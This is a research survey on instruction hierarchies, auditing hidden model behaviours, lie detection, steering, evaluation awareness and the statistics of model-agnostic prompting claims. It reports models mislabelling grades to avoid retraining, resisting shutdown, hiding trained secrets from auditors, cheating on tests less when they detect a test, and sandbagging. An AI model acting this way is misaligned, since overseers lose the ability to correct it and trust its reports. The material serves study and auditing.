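A developer trains an agent to follow certain policies, but the agent also receives instructions from the operator's system prompt, the user's requests, and any files or websites that contain commands. An instruction hierarchy is the order of priority that the developer trains the model to apply when these instructions conflict. The surrounding software does not enforce this learned order, so how strongly a model follows it can vary from one model to the next.

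Developers also differ in what they want a model to do when it objects to a request. Lynch and colleagues quote OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's Constitution. The Model Spec tells models to refuse to help with illicit behavior but not to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality". Claude's Constitution lets Claude act as a conscientious objector but tells it to prefer cautious steps, such as raising concerns or declining, to drastic ones. Google has published no comparable document for Gemini.

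An experiment by Lynch and colleagues shows how such priorities can change the effect of one instruction. They asked several models to grade 18 conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused on ethical grounds to follow an operator's instruction. The graders had to label each conversation compliant or non-compliant, so "non-compliant" was always correct. The prompt also warned that the developer would use conversations labelled non-compliant to train future models not to refuse in the same way.

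The Claude graders made 90 attempts each and gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of them. The rate was 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11% to 14% for GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence but kept the correct label the same, Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%, so the expected effect on training had evidently influenced its answers.

A stricter definition of "non-compliant" reduced wrong labels to between 7% and 23% on the Claude models, but their other responses differed. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the correct label in 92.2% of attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview gave no valid label in 75.6%, mostly because it declined to choose. The researchers chose conversations about AI welfare and surveillance, which Claude models often treat as morally important. GPT or Gemini might give more wrong labels on other subjects.

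Moving an instruction to a position of higher authority can make it less effective. A system prompt is supposed to outrank a user's message, yet most models in Palisade's tests resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt. This may be because the user's message then contained only the task, so the most recent and specific instruction was to finish it, but Palisade's results don't settle whether that is the reason.

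### Lower rates and guarantees

An instruction that lowers a failure rate doesn't set an upper limit on it. Suppose that each run of an agent has a 1% chance of a harmful act and that the runs are independent. Over 10,000 runs, the expected number of harmful acts is

10,000 × 0.01 = 100

and the chance of having none at all is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10^44. A company that uses an agent for 10,000 tasks a day should therefore expect about 100 failures a day, although a tester who tried the agent 100 times would have a 37% chance of seeing none.

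A model that passes all of n independent tests could still have a failure rate of up to roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which complied in all 1,000 runs, that limit is 0.3%, or 30 failures in 10,000 runs. Google DeepMind therefore doesn't claim that its wording is robust, and expects that some resistance might return with more runs or a modified task.

The limit also applies only to situations like those in the test. When Biyani and colleagues tested Qwen3.8 27B on real developers' conversations, it disobeyed 6.1% of all shutdown requests but 18.2% of those that simply told it to stop. An operator who relied on the average would underestimate how often the model disobeys a plain request to stop.

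A firmer limit has to come from outside the model. Perez points out that a model only produces a request to send an email or delete a file, and ordinary software carries it out. If the operator hasn't given that software permission to send email outside the company, the agent can't leak documents by email, regardless of its prompt or the model's response. Anthropic recommends human approval for actions that can't be undone. Such controls can have faults, but they don't depend on the model following instructions.

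## Prompting compared with fine-tuning and access to internals

Someone who can only send text to a model can't tell how much more they would have learned with fuller access. Researchers can measure the difference on open-weight models, because they can prompt these models, fine-tune them and read their activations. In most such studies, text-only methods did at least as well as "white-box" methods, which read or change activations. But the best text-only methods still missed a lot, and they used controls that many providers of closed models withhold.

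### Models trained to keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained open models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it.

| Secret | Model | How the model uses it | What the auditor must guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single word, such as "gold" | Gemma 2 9B | Gives hints about the word | The word, in one guess |
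| An encoded instruction in the prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | Follows it, for instance by replying in Polish | The instruction, in five guesses |
| The user's gender | Gemma 2 9B | Fits its advice to that gender | Male or female, in one guess |

On tasks that need the secret, each trained model did about as well as the original model when told the secret, so the training had worked. The auditor was a smaller language model that knew what kind of secret to look for. In the harder of two tests, it saw a direct question about the secret and the trained model's reply, which was often a refusal. It then received one more piece of evidence, either a new reply obtained by a text-only method or information taken from the activations.

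The most successful text-only methods had the model continue text the auditor had begun, either the model's own reply or the user's next message. With these methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender, though guessing would get the gender right half the time. Every method did poorly on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to training that strongly suppressed that one English word. Variants that worked around the suppression did notably better.

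The white-box methods included the logit lens, which shows the words a model's middle layers would predict, and sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into features people can label. Both improved the auditor's guesses about the instruction and the gender, but by less than the continuations did. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret often leaves no trace in the activations. When the auditor asked ordinary questions that made the model use its secret, white-box evidence helped in most settings. Which kind of access works better therefore depends partly on what the auditor asks.

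The comparison also depends on how the researchers trained the models. In an earlier draft of the study, white-box methods looked unrealistically effective on the models with a secret word, because a small, narrow training set had biased the activations towards the secret. Cywiński and colleagues corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training set.

Cywiński and colleagues call a method black-box if it only feeds tokens to the model and samples its output. That includes writing the start of the model's reply and having the model continue the user's turn, which many commercial interfaces don't allow, including those of recent Claude models. A third text-only method needs only a long ordinary message filled with examples of assistants revealing secrets, but it failed on the models they tested. The auditor saw very little of each model, though, and the researchers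 note that a person or a capable model might uncover the same secrets through a longer conversation.

### Looking for an unknown behavior

Auditors of a real model seldom know what kind of secret to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's geopolitical interests or withholding information from users who might harm animals. The researchers taught each behavior in two ways, through sample conversations or through documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

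The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run, it questioned a model at length and then listed ten guesses. The run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent did 16 runs on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, all of which included ordinary chat. The table shows results for eight of the sets.

| Tools in addition to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
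| Continuing a reply, a user's turn or plain text, at the agent's initiative | 34.5–35.0% |
| Continuing replies, in bulk | 51.6% |
| Continuing the user's turn, in bulk | 53.2% |
| Continuing plain text, in bulk | 58.0% |

In the bulk versions, a second model writes many varied openings, and the agent receives all the results. When the agent used these tools on its own initiative, it succeeded about 17 to 23 points less often, even though it had the same access to the model. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it. Comparisons between levels of access therefore also reflect how well the tools were built.

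The five white-box tools had mixed results. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 points on those models and by 3.8 points on models that had learned from conversations. Across all four groups, the white-box tools did about as well as chat alone. One tool pulled this average down considerably. It shifted the model's activations towards honesty, and the agent succeeded in only 22.3% of runs with it because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The other four tools averaged about three points higher than chat alone.

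Someone auditing a current Claude model through Anthropic's interface can chat with it but can't have it continue a partly written reply. Their relevant figure is therefore closer to 35.5% than to 58.0%, and at that level text-based methods have no clear advantage over white-box tools.

How a model learned its behavior mattered as much as the tool. Continuing plain text in bulk found the behavior in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents. The implied rate on the other two groups is about 31%. Models that learned from documents evidently reveal more when they write something like a document. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, the tools averaged 22.2%, and none beat chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which group best resembles future models.

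No tool was best for every behavior. One group of models was skeptical of AI regulation. Chat alone detected this in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoders raised that to 8, and activation oracles (models trained to describe activations in words) raised it to 14. Two of the bulk text tools reached 15. Other models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped detect this, but generating many continuations of the user's turn revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the model.

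The agent also wasted good evidence. One model cheated on programming tests, and the sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about coding and puzzles and missed the cheating. A better investigator might get more from the same white-box tools.

### Making models honest and detecting lies

Prompts can also add to the effect of fine-tuning. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, a test of 32 models built to be dishonest in different ways. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, the best single method was fine-tuning the models on unrelated examples of honest answers to prompts that encouraged deception. This raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65%. Because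 these prompts were used on models that had already been fine-tuned, the figures don't measure the effect of the prompts alone.

Fine-tuning had less of an advantage in detecting lies. A 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports that fine-tuned detectors barely beat models that were only prompted to judge when the kinds of lie were unfamiliar. Larger prompted models often did better than the fine-tuned ones. The post adds that a lie detector scores only assertions, and a model can hide a great deal without asserting anything false.

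In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving describe a further problem with tests of lie detectors, which is that the model being tested may not be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue, but training may instead have changed its belief or taught it the sentence as a reflex. *Did you lie?* examines seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and finds only limited evidence that most of them hold the belief they deny. If a model has no contrary belief, a prompt or a probe of its activations has not failed when it doesn't find one. Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 reasoning models and used the models' written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. The secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues are less open to this objection, because they had to use the secret to do well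 on the test tasks.

### Steering a model from the inside

Researchers can also use activations to change what a model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with prompting and fine-tuning on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. One task was to bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated requests. The other was to detect whether a text contained a concept.

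The simplest white-box method in the comparison is difference-in-means. Let h be the activations at one token. The researcher averages h over texts that contain the concept and over texts that don't, and subtracts:

w = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

Researchers detect the concept in a new text by computing h · w, which is large when the activations h point in the same direction as w. They steer the model by replacing h with h + αw as the model generates text, where α sets the strength. Most of the white-box methods learn w from labelled examples. Wu and colleagues used 144 examples per concept. GPT-4o mini wrote the half that contain the concept, and the model to be steered wrote the other half. Sparse autoencoders find their directions without labels.

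A language model graded each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: how well it included the concept, how well it addressed the request and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give

3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5

and a single zero makes the whole score zero. Strong steering that fills an answer with bridges but ruins the grammar therefore earns nothing. To keep the comparison fair, Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on half of the test requests and scored it on the other half.

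Prompting scored highest at steering, followed by fine-tuning. The only white-box method competitive with these two was ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues had designed themselves. It trains a single direction for both detection and steering. Sparse autoencoders did worse than both ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means. Methods such as difference-in-means did best at detecting concepts.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the verdict on sparse autoencoders. It applies AxBench's ratings to Gemma 2 9B, using material from several Stack Exchange forums, and argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. This is a weaker claim than saying they outperform prompting, because difference-in-means is also a simple baseline.

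Wu and colleagues' results suggest that users who want to change a model's style or subject lose little by prompting it instead of using its internals, at least on small models and ordinary requests. The results are less reassuring for auditors, who mainly need to detect things. However, the concepts in AxBench were visible in the text and came with labelled examples, which an auditor searching for an unknown behavior does not have.

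### Whether text is enough for an audit

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors need more than a model's text output. With access to the weights, auditors can use stronger methods to search for failures, study the activations and fine-tune the model to see what it can do. With documents about the training data and the developer's own tests, they can choose better questions. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should always state what access they had, so that readers can judge how much it means when an audit finds no problems. Cywiński and colleagues noted in 2025 that outside auditors of unreleased models still generally had only black-box access.

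The later experiments count against one part of this case, because current tools for reading activations often find less than a well-organised series of text inputs does. But anyone who holds the weights can also run every text-only method, including those a commercial interface blocks. The three best tools in AuditBench need only text in principle, but an outsider might need the weights, or the provider's special permission, to use them on a closed model.

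Average success rates also don't answer an auditor's main question, which is whether a particular model has a hidden fault. Let p be the chance, before the audit, that it has one, and d the chance that the audit would find it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the chance that a fault remains after the audit finds nothing is

p(1 − d) / [ p(1 − d) + (1 − p) ]

Suppose the chance p that a model has a hidden fault is 10%. If the detection rate d is 58%, the best average in AuditBench, a clean result lowers that chance to 4.5%. If d is 22%, the average on the hardest models, the chance falls only to 8%. Both figures overstate the value of a clean result, because an audit in AuditBench succeeds if any one of ten guesses is right, while a real auditor would have to work out which guess was right.

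The same method tends to miss the same behaviors, as when chat overlooked the bias against AI regulation in 15 of 16 runs. Repeating the audit therefore helps less than it would if each attempt had an independent 35.5% chance of success, in which case 16 attempts would almost certainly find the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 auditing exercise by Taylor and colleagues, in which text-only access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

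When a text-only audit finds a behavior, the result is good evidence because other people can send the same messages and see the behavior for themselves. If the audit doesn't find the behavior, that shows only that those messages didn't produce it. A white-box audit that finds nothing doesn't rule out the behavior either, since white-box audits also missed many of the planted behaviors.

### Models that recognise a test

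An audit can also fail because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines some models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This figure alone doesn't show that the test results were wrong, because the model may have considered the possibility without acting on it.

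A small experiment suggests that awareness of testing can change a model's behavior considerably, and more in one version than in another. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Claude models on a task designed to tempt them into cheating. With the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." added to the start of the prompt, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

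peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. Other results in the post point the same way. Across a whole benchmark of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task that nobody had built as a trap, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5 does. Its low score on the benchmark may therefore reflect an ability to recognise traps more than greater honesty.

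Access to internals helps here because a model can represent a situation as a test without writing that it is one. In Anthropic's audits, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how much awareness of a test shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. A score of 6 means that the internal evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice. This standard is stricter than AISI's, so the 43% and the 96% don't conflict.

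cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Researchers with internal access can investigate this by suppressing the signs of awareness and running the same test again, as they did in the blackmail test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A customer can only reword the scenario, which changes the task as well as the model's awareness, and can't read Claude's raw reasoning to see whether the rewording worked.

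### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Outsiders can't read the activations of GPT, Gemini or Claude, so the studies above that compared text-only with white-box tools used Gemma and Llama. Applying their results to closed models means assuming that those models are like Gemma and Llama in the relevant way. Chlenski and colleagues found little support for that assumption when they tested transferred prompts. They also measured whether models rely on the same parts of a text to reach their answers.

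They used BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. For each question x, they computed how strongly a model favored "true":

ℓ(x) = log P(true | x) − log P(false | x)

They then removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change in ℓ, which shows how much the model's answer depended on that sentence. For each pair of models, they measured how well one model's numbers predicted the other's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the same 11 models as in the transfer tests, the median was 0.718 for the answers but 0.451 for the effects of removing sentences. When they removed single words instead, the median for the effects fell to 0.168.

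Models can therefore give the same answer for different reasons, though the gap between the two figures comes partly from pooling the questions. Any two competent models will mostly answer "true" to true statements and "false" to false ones, which raises the first figure. Among questions whose correct answer is "true", the medians are 0.498 and 0.428.

Internal measurements made the models look misleadingly similar. Attention scores, which measure how much a model draws on each part of the text, agreed closely between open models (median 0.904) but barely indicated which sentences mattered to the answers (median 0.002). An auditor who found the same attention pattern in several open models would have little reason to conclude that a closed model reaches its answers the same way.

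An open model can still be a useful stand-in for a closed one on some questions. On BoolQ, Qwen 2.5 14B was the best open substitute for GPT-4o. Chlenski and colleagues separated out the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer. On these, Qwen's most important sentence was also GPT-4o's 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% for picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question. On the remaining questions, the rate fell to 47%.

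The check needs token probabilities from the closed model. Chlenski and colleagues left out Claude and the GPT-5 family because their interfaces don't return these probabilities, so nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can use this method to measure how well an open model stands in for those models.

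## How to test the claim that a technique is model-agnostic

The claim that a technique is model-agnostic extends results from tested models to untested ones, including some that developers haven't trained yet. To judge the claim, researchers need to estimate how much the technique's gain varies from model to model, as well as its average size.

### The average gain and the spread around it

The technique's gain over the baseline prompt on model m, Δ_m, has two parts:

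Δ_m = μ + γ_m

Here μ is the average gain over all the models the claim covers, and γ_m is the difference between model m's gain and that average. Statisticians call γ_m an interaction because it depends on the combination of technique and model. Its standard deviation, τ, measures how widely the gain varies between models.

The technique helps on every model only if μ + γ_m is above zero for all of them, and it helps by a similar amount only if τ is small compared with μ. A large average gain guarantees neither. If the gains follow a bell curve, a technique with μ = 4 points and τ = 4 lowers the score on 16% of models, while one with μ = 2 and τ = 0.5 lowers it on about 3 in 100,000. The second technique is much closer to being model-agnostic, although its average gain is half as large.

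Chen and colleagues, who devised STRATEGY-INDUCT, tested instructions written by GPT-4o on three sizes of Llama 3.1. Performance improved on all three, but the gains were smaller for larger models, at 7.9% on the smallest, 5.3% on the middle one and 4.0% on the largest.

The direction of an effect can differ too. In *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) put the same nine-token fragment of a table of contents before the input to six small open models. Each model then repeatedly chose its most likely next token, and the researcher measured how often it ended up repeating one token forever. The fragment raised that share to 98% or more on two models and lowered it to below 2% on the other four. The test is artificial and reveals little about ordinary prompts, but it shows the risk of generalizing from two models. Vera Zúñiga concluded that the effect always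 had the same direction after the share fell in 18 out of 18 tests on two models, but results on two of the next seven models contradicted this.

Measured gains also contain random error. Rudyk and colleagues' contrastive prompt changed the number of coding tasks Mistral 7B solved by −3, +7 and +9 in three runs of the same 195 tasks. If researchers run each model once, they can easily mistake such noise for a difference between models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that adding questions, wordings and repeats reduces some kinds of uncertainty, but not the uncertainty from the choice of model. Even with several models, τ is hard to estimate. In simulated data from *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), with three models rating the same texts, the confidence interval for the variance between models ran from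 0.020 to 4.136.

### A perfect record in a few families

Suppose a technique fails in a share f of all model families, and researchers test it in n families drawn independently. The chance that it helps in all n is (1 − f)^n. The largest f that would still produce such a perfect record 5% of the time is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the share of families where the technique fails.

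| Families tested, all with a gain | Upper bound on the share where it fails |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

Models from the same developer don't count as independent samples. Verbalized Sampling increased variety on all ten models in its main experiments, but these came from six developers, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 39%, not 26%. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 families without a failure, and testing that many may not be possible. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) covers 67 models, from the best commercial ones to small open ones, but they come from only 21 providers. If a technique worked for all 21, the bound would still be 13%.

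### Six gains and a forecast for the seventh

The size of each gain carries more information than a count of wins. Take six families with invented gains of +8, +6, +5, +4, +1 and −3 points. Their mean is 3.5 and their standard deviation, s, is 3.94. With six values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.57, which gives two different ranges:

- for the average gain, 3.5 ± 2.57 × s / √6, or about −0.6 to 7.6
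- for the gain in a seventh family, 3.5 ± 2.57 × s × √(1 + 1/6), or about −7.4 to 14.4

Papers usually report the first range, called a confidence interval, but someone deciding whether to use the technique on a new model needs the second, called a prediction interval. In this example, the prediction interval is so wide that the technique could plausibly lower the new model's score by seven points or raise it by fourteen, even though it helped in five of the six families.

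Testing more families narrows the confidence interval much more than the prediction interval. With 60 families and the same mean and standard deviation, the confidence interval shrinks to between 2.5 and 4.5, so the average gain is clearly positive. The prediction interval still runs from −4.4 to 11.4, because it reflects real differences between models that more testing can't remove.

### Why model families are not independent draws

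Both calculations assume that each family is an independent draw, but developers train on much of the same web text. Some also train on text from other companies' models, either generated on purpose or collected from the web. Their preference data may also be similar if raters everywhere tend to favor familiar text.

The effects show up in models' mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On a second set of 349 models and harder questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two models from the same company agreed more often, but so did any two accurate models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer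 in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong. Some agreement would arise even between unrelated models, because some wrong options are more tempting and some answer keys contain errors.

Choosing models from different families reduces the overlap in their errors only slightly. Chen measured the correlation between errors for 15 models available in 2026 on a mixture of tests, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. It averaged 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, to classify claims as true or false. The correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, and two probes classified the same false claim as true 9.8% of the time within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, pairs from different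 families shared slightly more mistakes than pairs from the same family.

A standard formula converts such correlations into an effective number of independent sources. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) studied nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences were related. With a correlation of φ = 0.391, the nine models provided as much information as 2.18 independent ones. If the gains from a technique were as closely correlated across families, testing it in ten families would give little more information about the average gain than testing it in two independent ones.

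However, models that make similar mistakes don't necessarily benefit from the same prompt changes. In the tests by Chlenski and colleagues, a prompt's effect on one model poorly predicted its effect on another.

### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Different models also give similar replies to open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 replies to each request from each model. They measured similarity by the cosine between embeddings, as in the tests of Verbalized Sampling. The average similarity between replies from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and training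 on model-written text as possible causes, but they can't check because developers keep the details secret.

Those averages look less striking beside a suitable comparison. Replies to unrelated requests score about 0.11, but they share no topic or format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs scored 0.70 to 0.72. Some excess similarity remained, since the original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as these did.

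Nobody knows how much of this excess is specific to models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time written by 15 newer models involved a river, but people have long compared time to a river. The team tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but dropped it because they suspected that models had written most of the answers.

### Real transfer that may not last

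If current models share some feature because of their common training, a technique that exploits it can work on all of them. One more term in the equation represents this:

Δ_m = μ + c + γ_m

Here c is the part of the gain that comes from what current models have in common. Tests on current models can estimate only μ + c, however many families they cover. If the gains vary little, a user can reasonably expect the technique to work on the next model built in the same way. A model trained on different data or by a different method would have another value of c, and the earlier tests can't be used to estimate it.

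Step-by-step instructions became less useful once developers trained models to reason without being asked. Testing them on every model family available in 2022 would not have predicted that. Verbalized Sampling could also become less useful if developers found a training method that preserved variety, because direct prompting would then leave little variety to recover.

### Wording and format

Testing a technique means choosing a particular wording for it, and models differ in which changes to a prompt lower their accuracy. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered test questions without changing the correct answers. The table shows the largest drop in accuracy from each kind of change, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

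| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra symbols around the prompt | Added personas or emotional phrases | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos lower every model's score by a similar amount, while extra symbols lower Llama 3.1 8B's score by over 20 points and GPT-5's by less than one. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. The figures in the table somewhat overstate typical sensitivity, since each shows the worst result from several changes and comes from one run.

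The position of the instruction can matter even more. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026), five small open models from five families sorted news items by topic and film reviews by sentiment. Separating the instruction from the text lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 points in all ten combinations of model and task, but had no consistent effect on two reasoning tests. A researcher who adds a technique and moves the instruction at the same time could easily mistake the effect of the move for an effect of the technique.

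### Errors in scoring the answers

Some apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the way researchers score the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, when the open models were scored by which answer option had the highest probability, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model read the written replies and judged whether they matched the correct answer, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The rankings of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

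This reply explains a good deal, but some sensitivity remains. When people checked a sample of the answers, correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of questions, and for only 52% on GPQA Diamond. Average accuracy can hold steady while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues varied templates rather than adding typos, and Romanou and colleagues also found paraphrases mostly harmless, except with GPT-5, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

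A faulty scoring rule can make a technique look harmful in every family. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked their five models to reason step by step, accuracy on ARC-Challenge seemed to fall from 71–90% to 10–20%. Their program had checked for the answer only at the start of the reply or the start of its last line. Rescoring the same replies with a different rule recovered most of the lost accuracy.

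### Weak baselines

A result can also hold in many model families because the baseline is too weak. On one of the three datasets Kohli used to test a panel of nine judges, majority voting was right 72.0% of the time and the average judge 67.5%, so the panel appears to add 4.5 points. But the best single judge, Qwen3 32B, scored 71.8%, which reduces the panel's advantage to 0.2 points. On another dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone beat the panel by 6.5 points. Picking the best judge after seeing the results inflates its score a little, but hardly by 6.5 points.

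For prompting techniques, the equivalent is a simple prompt that uses about as many calls and tokens as the technique, such as the plain list prompt for Verbalized Sampling.

### Judges that favor their own family

Researchers often have a language model grade answers to questions with no fixed solution. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers from all four. They measured bias by comparing how different judges rated the same family's answers, which separates a judge's preference for its own family from the quality of that family's answers. All four families favored their own, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points, and Qwen and Yi showed the same bias of 7.6 points. A simpler check, comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, gave 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi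 because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

Other studies differ on which families are biased. *Play Favorites* (2025) found a preference in GPT and Claude judges but none in Llama or Mistral judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges of medical answers ranked their own family's answers an average of 1.27 places higher than other judges did, though that average includes judges ranking their own answers.

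A constant bias in the judge does little harm to a test of a technique, because it affects the model's answers both with and without the technique. Bias can distort the test when the technique changes how familiar the text is to the judge. In tests by Awuni and colleagues, judges assigned about twice as high a probability to each token of their own family's text, and accounting for this removed 61% of their measured preference for that text. A prompt that makes writing more unusual might therefore lower its score for that reason alone, and by more with some judges than with others.

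### Many comparisons and missing failures

A useless technique tested in 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one statistically significant result. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) uses the phrase in its title to mean false conclusions that arise when researchers can freely choose models, prompts and settings.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, measured how often false effects found on one model reappear on the next one released. They built two tasks with no real effect to find: detecting AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, and judging which of two days' meals had fewer calories. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings across 20 models. In 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second, a combination that produced a false effect on one model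 failed to do so on the next.

The second figure is limited evidence that models differ. A model counted as showing a false effect if it chose the later day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. A model guessing at random would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, so a false effect that arose by chance on one model would fail to appear on the next about 69% of the time. The failures to carry over may therefore reflect chance as much as differences between models.

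Either way, the remedy that Thomas and colleagues propose would catch the error. Researchers publish their prompts, scoring rules and list of eligible models in advance, then run the deciding test on the first eligible model released afterwards, so nobody can have tuned the prompts to it. When Thomas and colleagues did this in March 2026, six of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model failed on the first eligible new model, Grok 4.20.

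Unreported failures cause a similar problem. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the case of min-p, a sampling method that its developers said made text more varied. The original study left out a third of the scores collected from human raters. An earlier reanalysis of the full data, led by Schaeffer, found no advantage over ordinary sampling. Omitting models would distort the upper bound on the failure rate in the same way. If a technique helped in six families and the researchers left out two others where it failed, the upper bound is 60%, not 39%.

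### What a paper should report

A paper that calls a technique model-agnostic should report:

- whether it means that the technique runs, helps, or helps by a similar amount, and for which kinds of model
- the exact version, date and settings of every model, including whether it reasons before answering
- the full prompts, including where the instruction stands, and results for several wordings
- the gain on every model tried, with its uncertainty over repeated runs, including models where the technique failed or could not run
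- the spread of gains between families and a prediction interval for a new family
- results against the best simple prompt that costs about the same
- the scoring rule, with a check by hand of replies to each prompt, and judges from more than one family
- how many prompts and settings the researchers tried before choosing the final ones
- a result on at least one model that played no part in developing the technique, ideally one released after the researchers had published their plan
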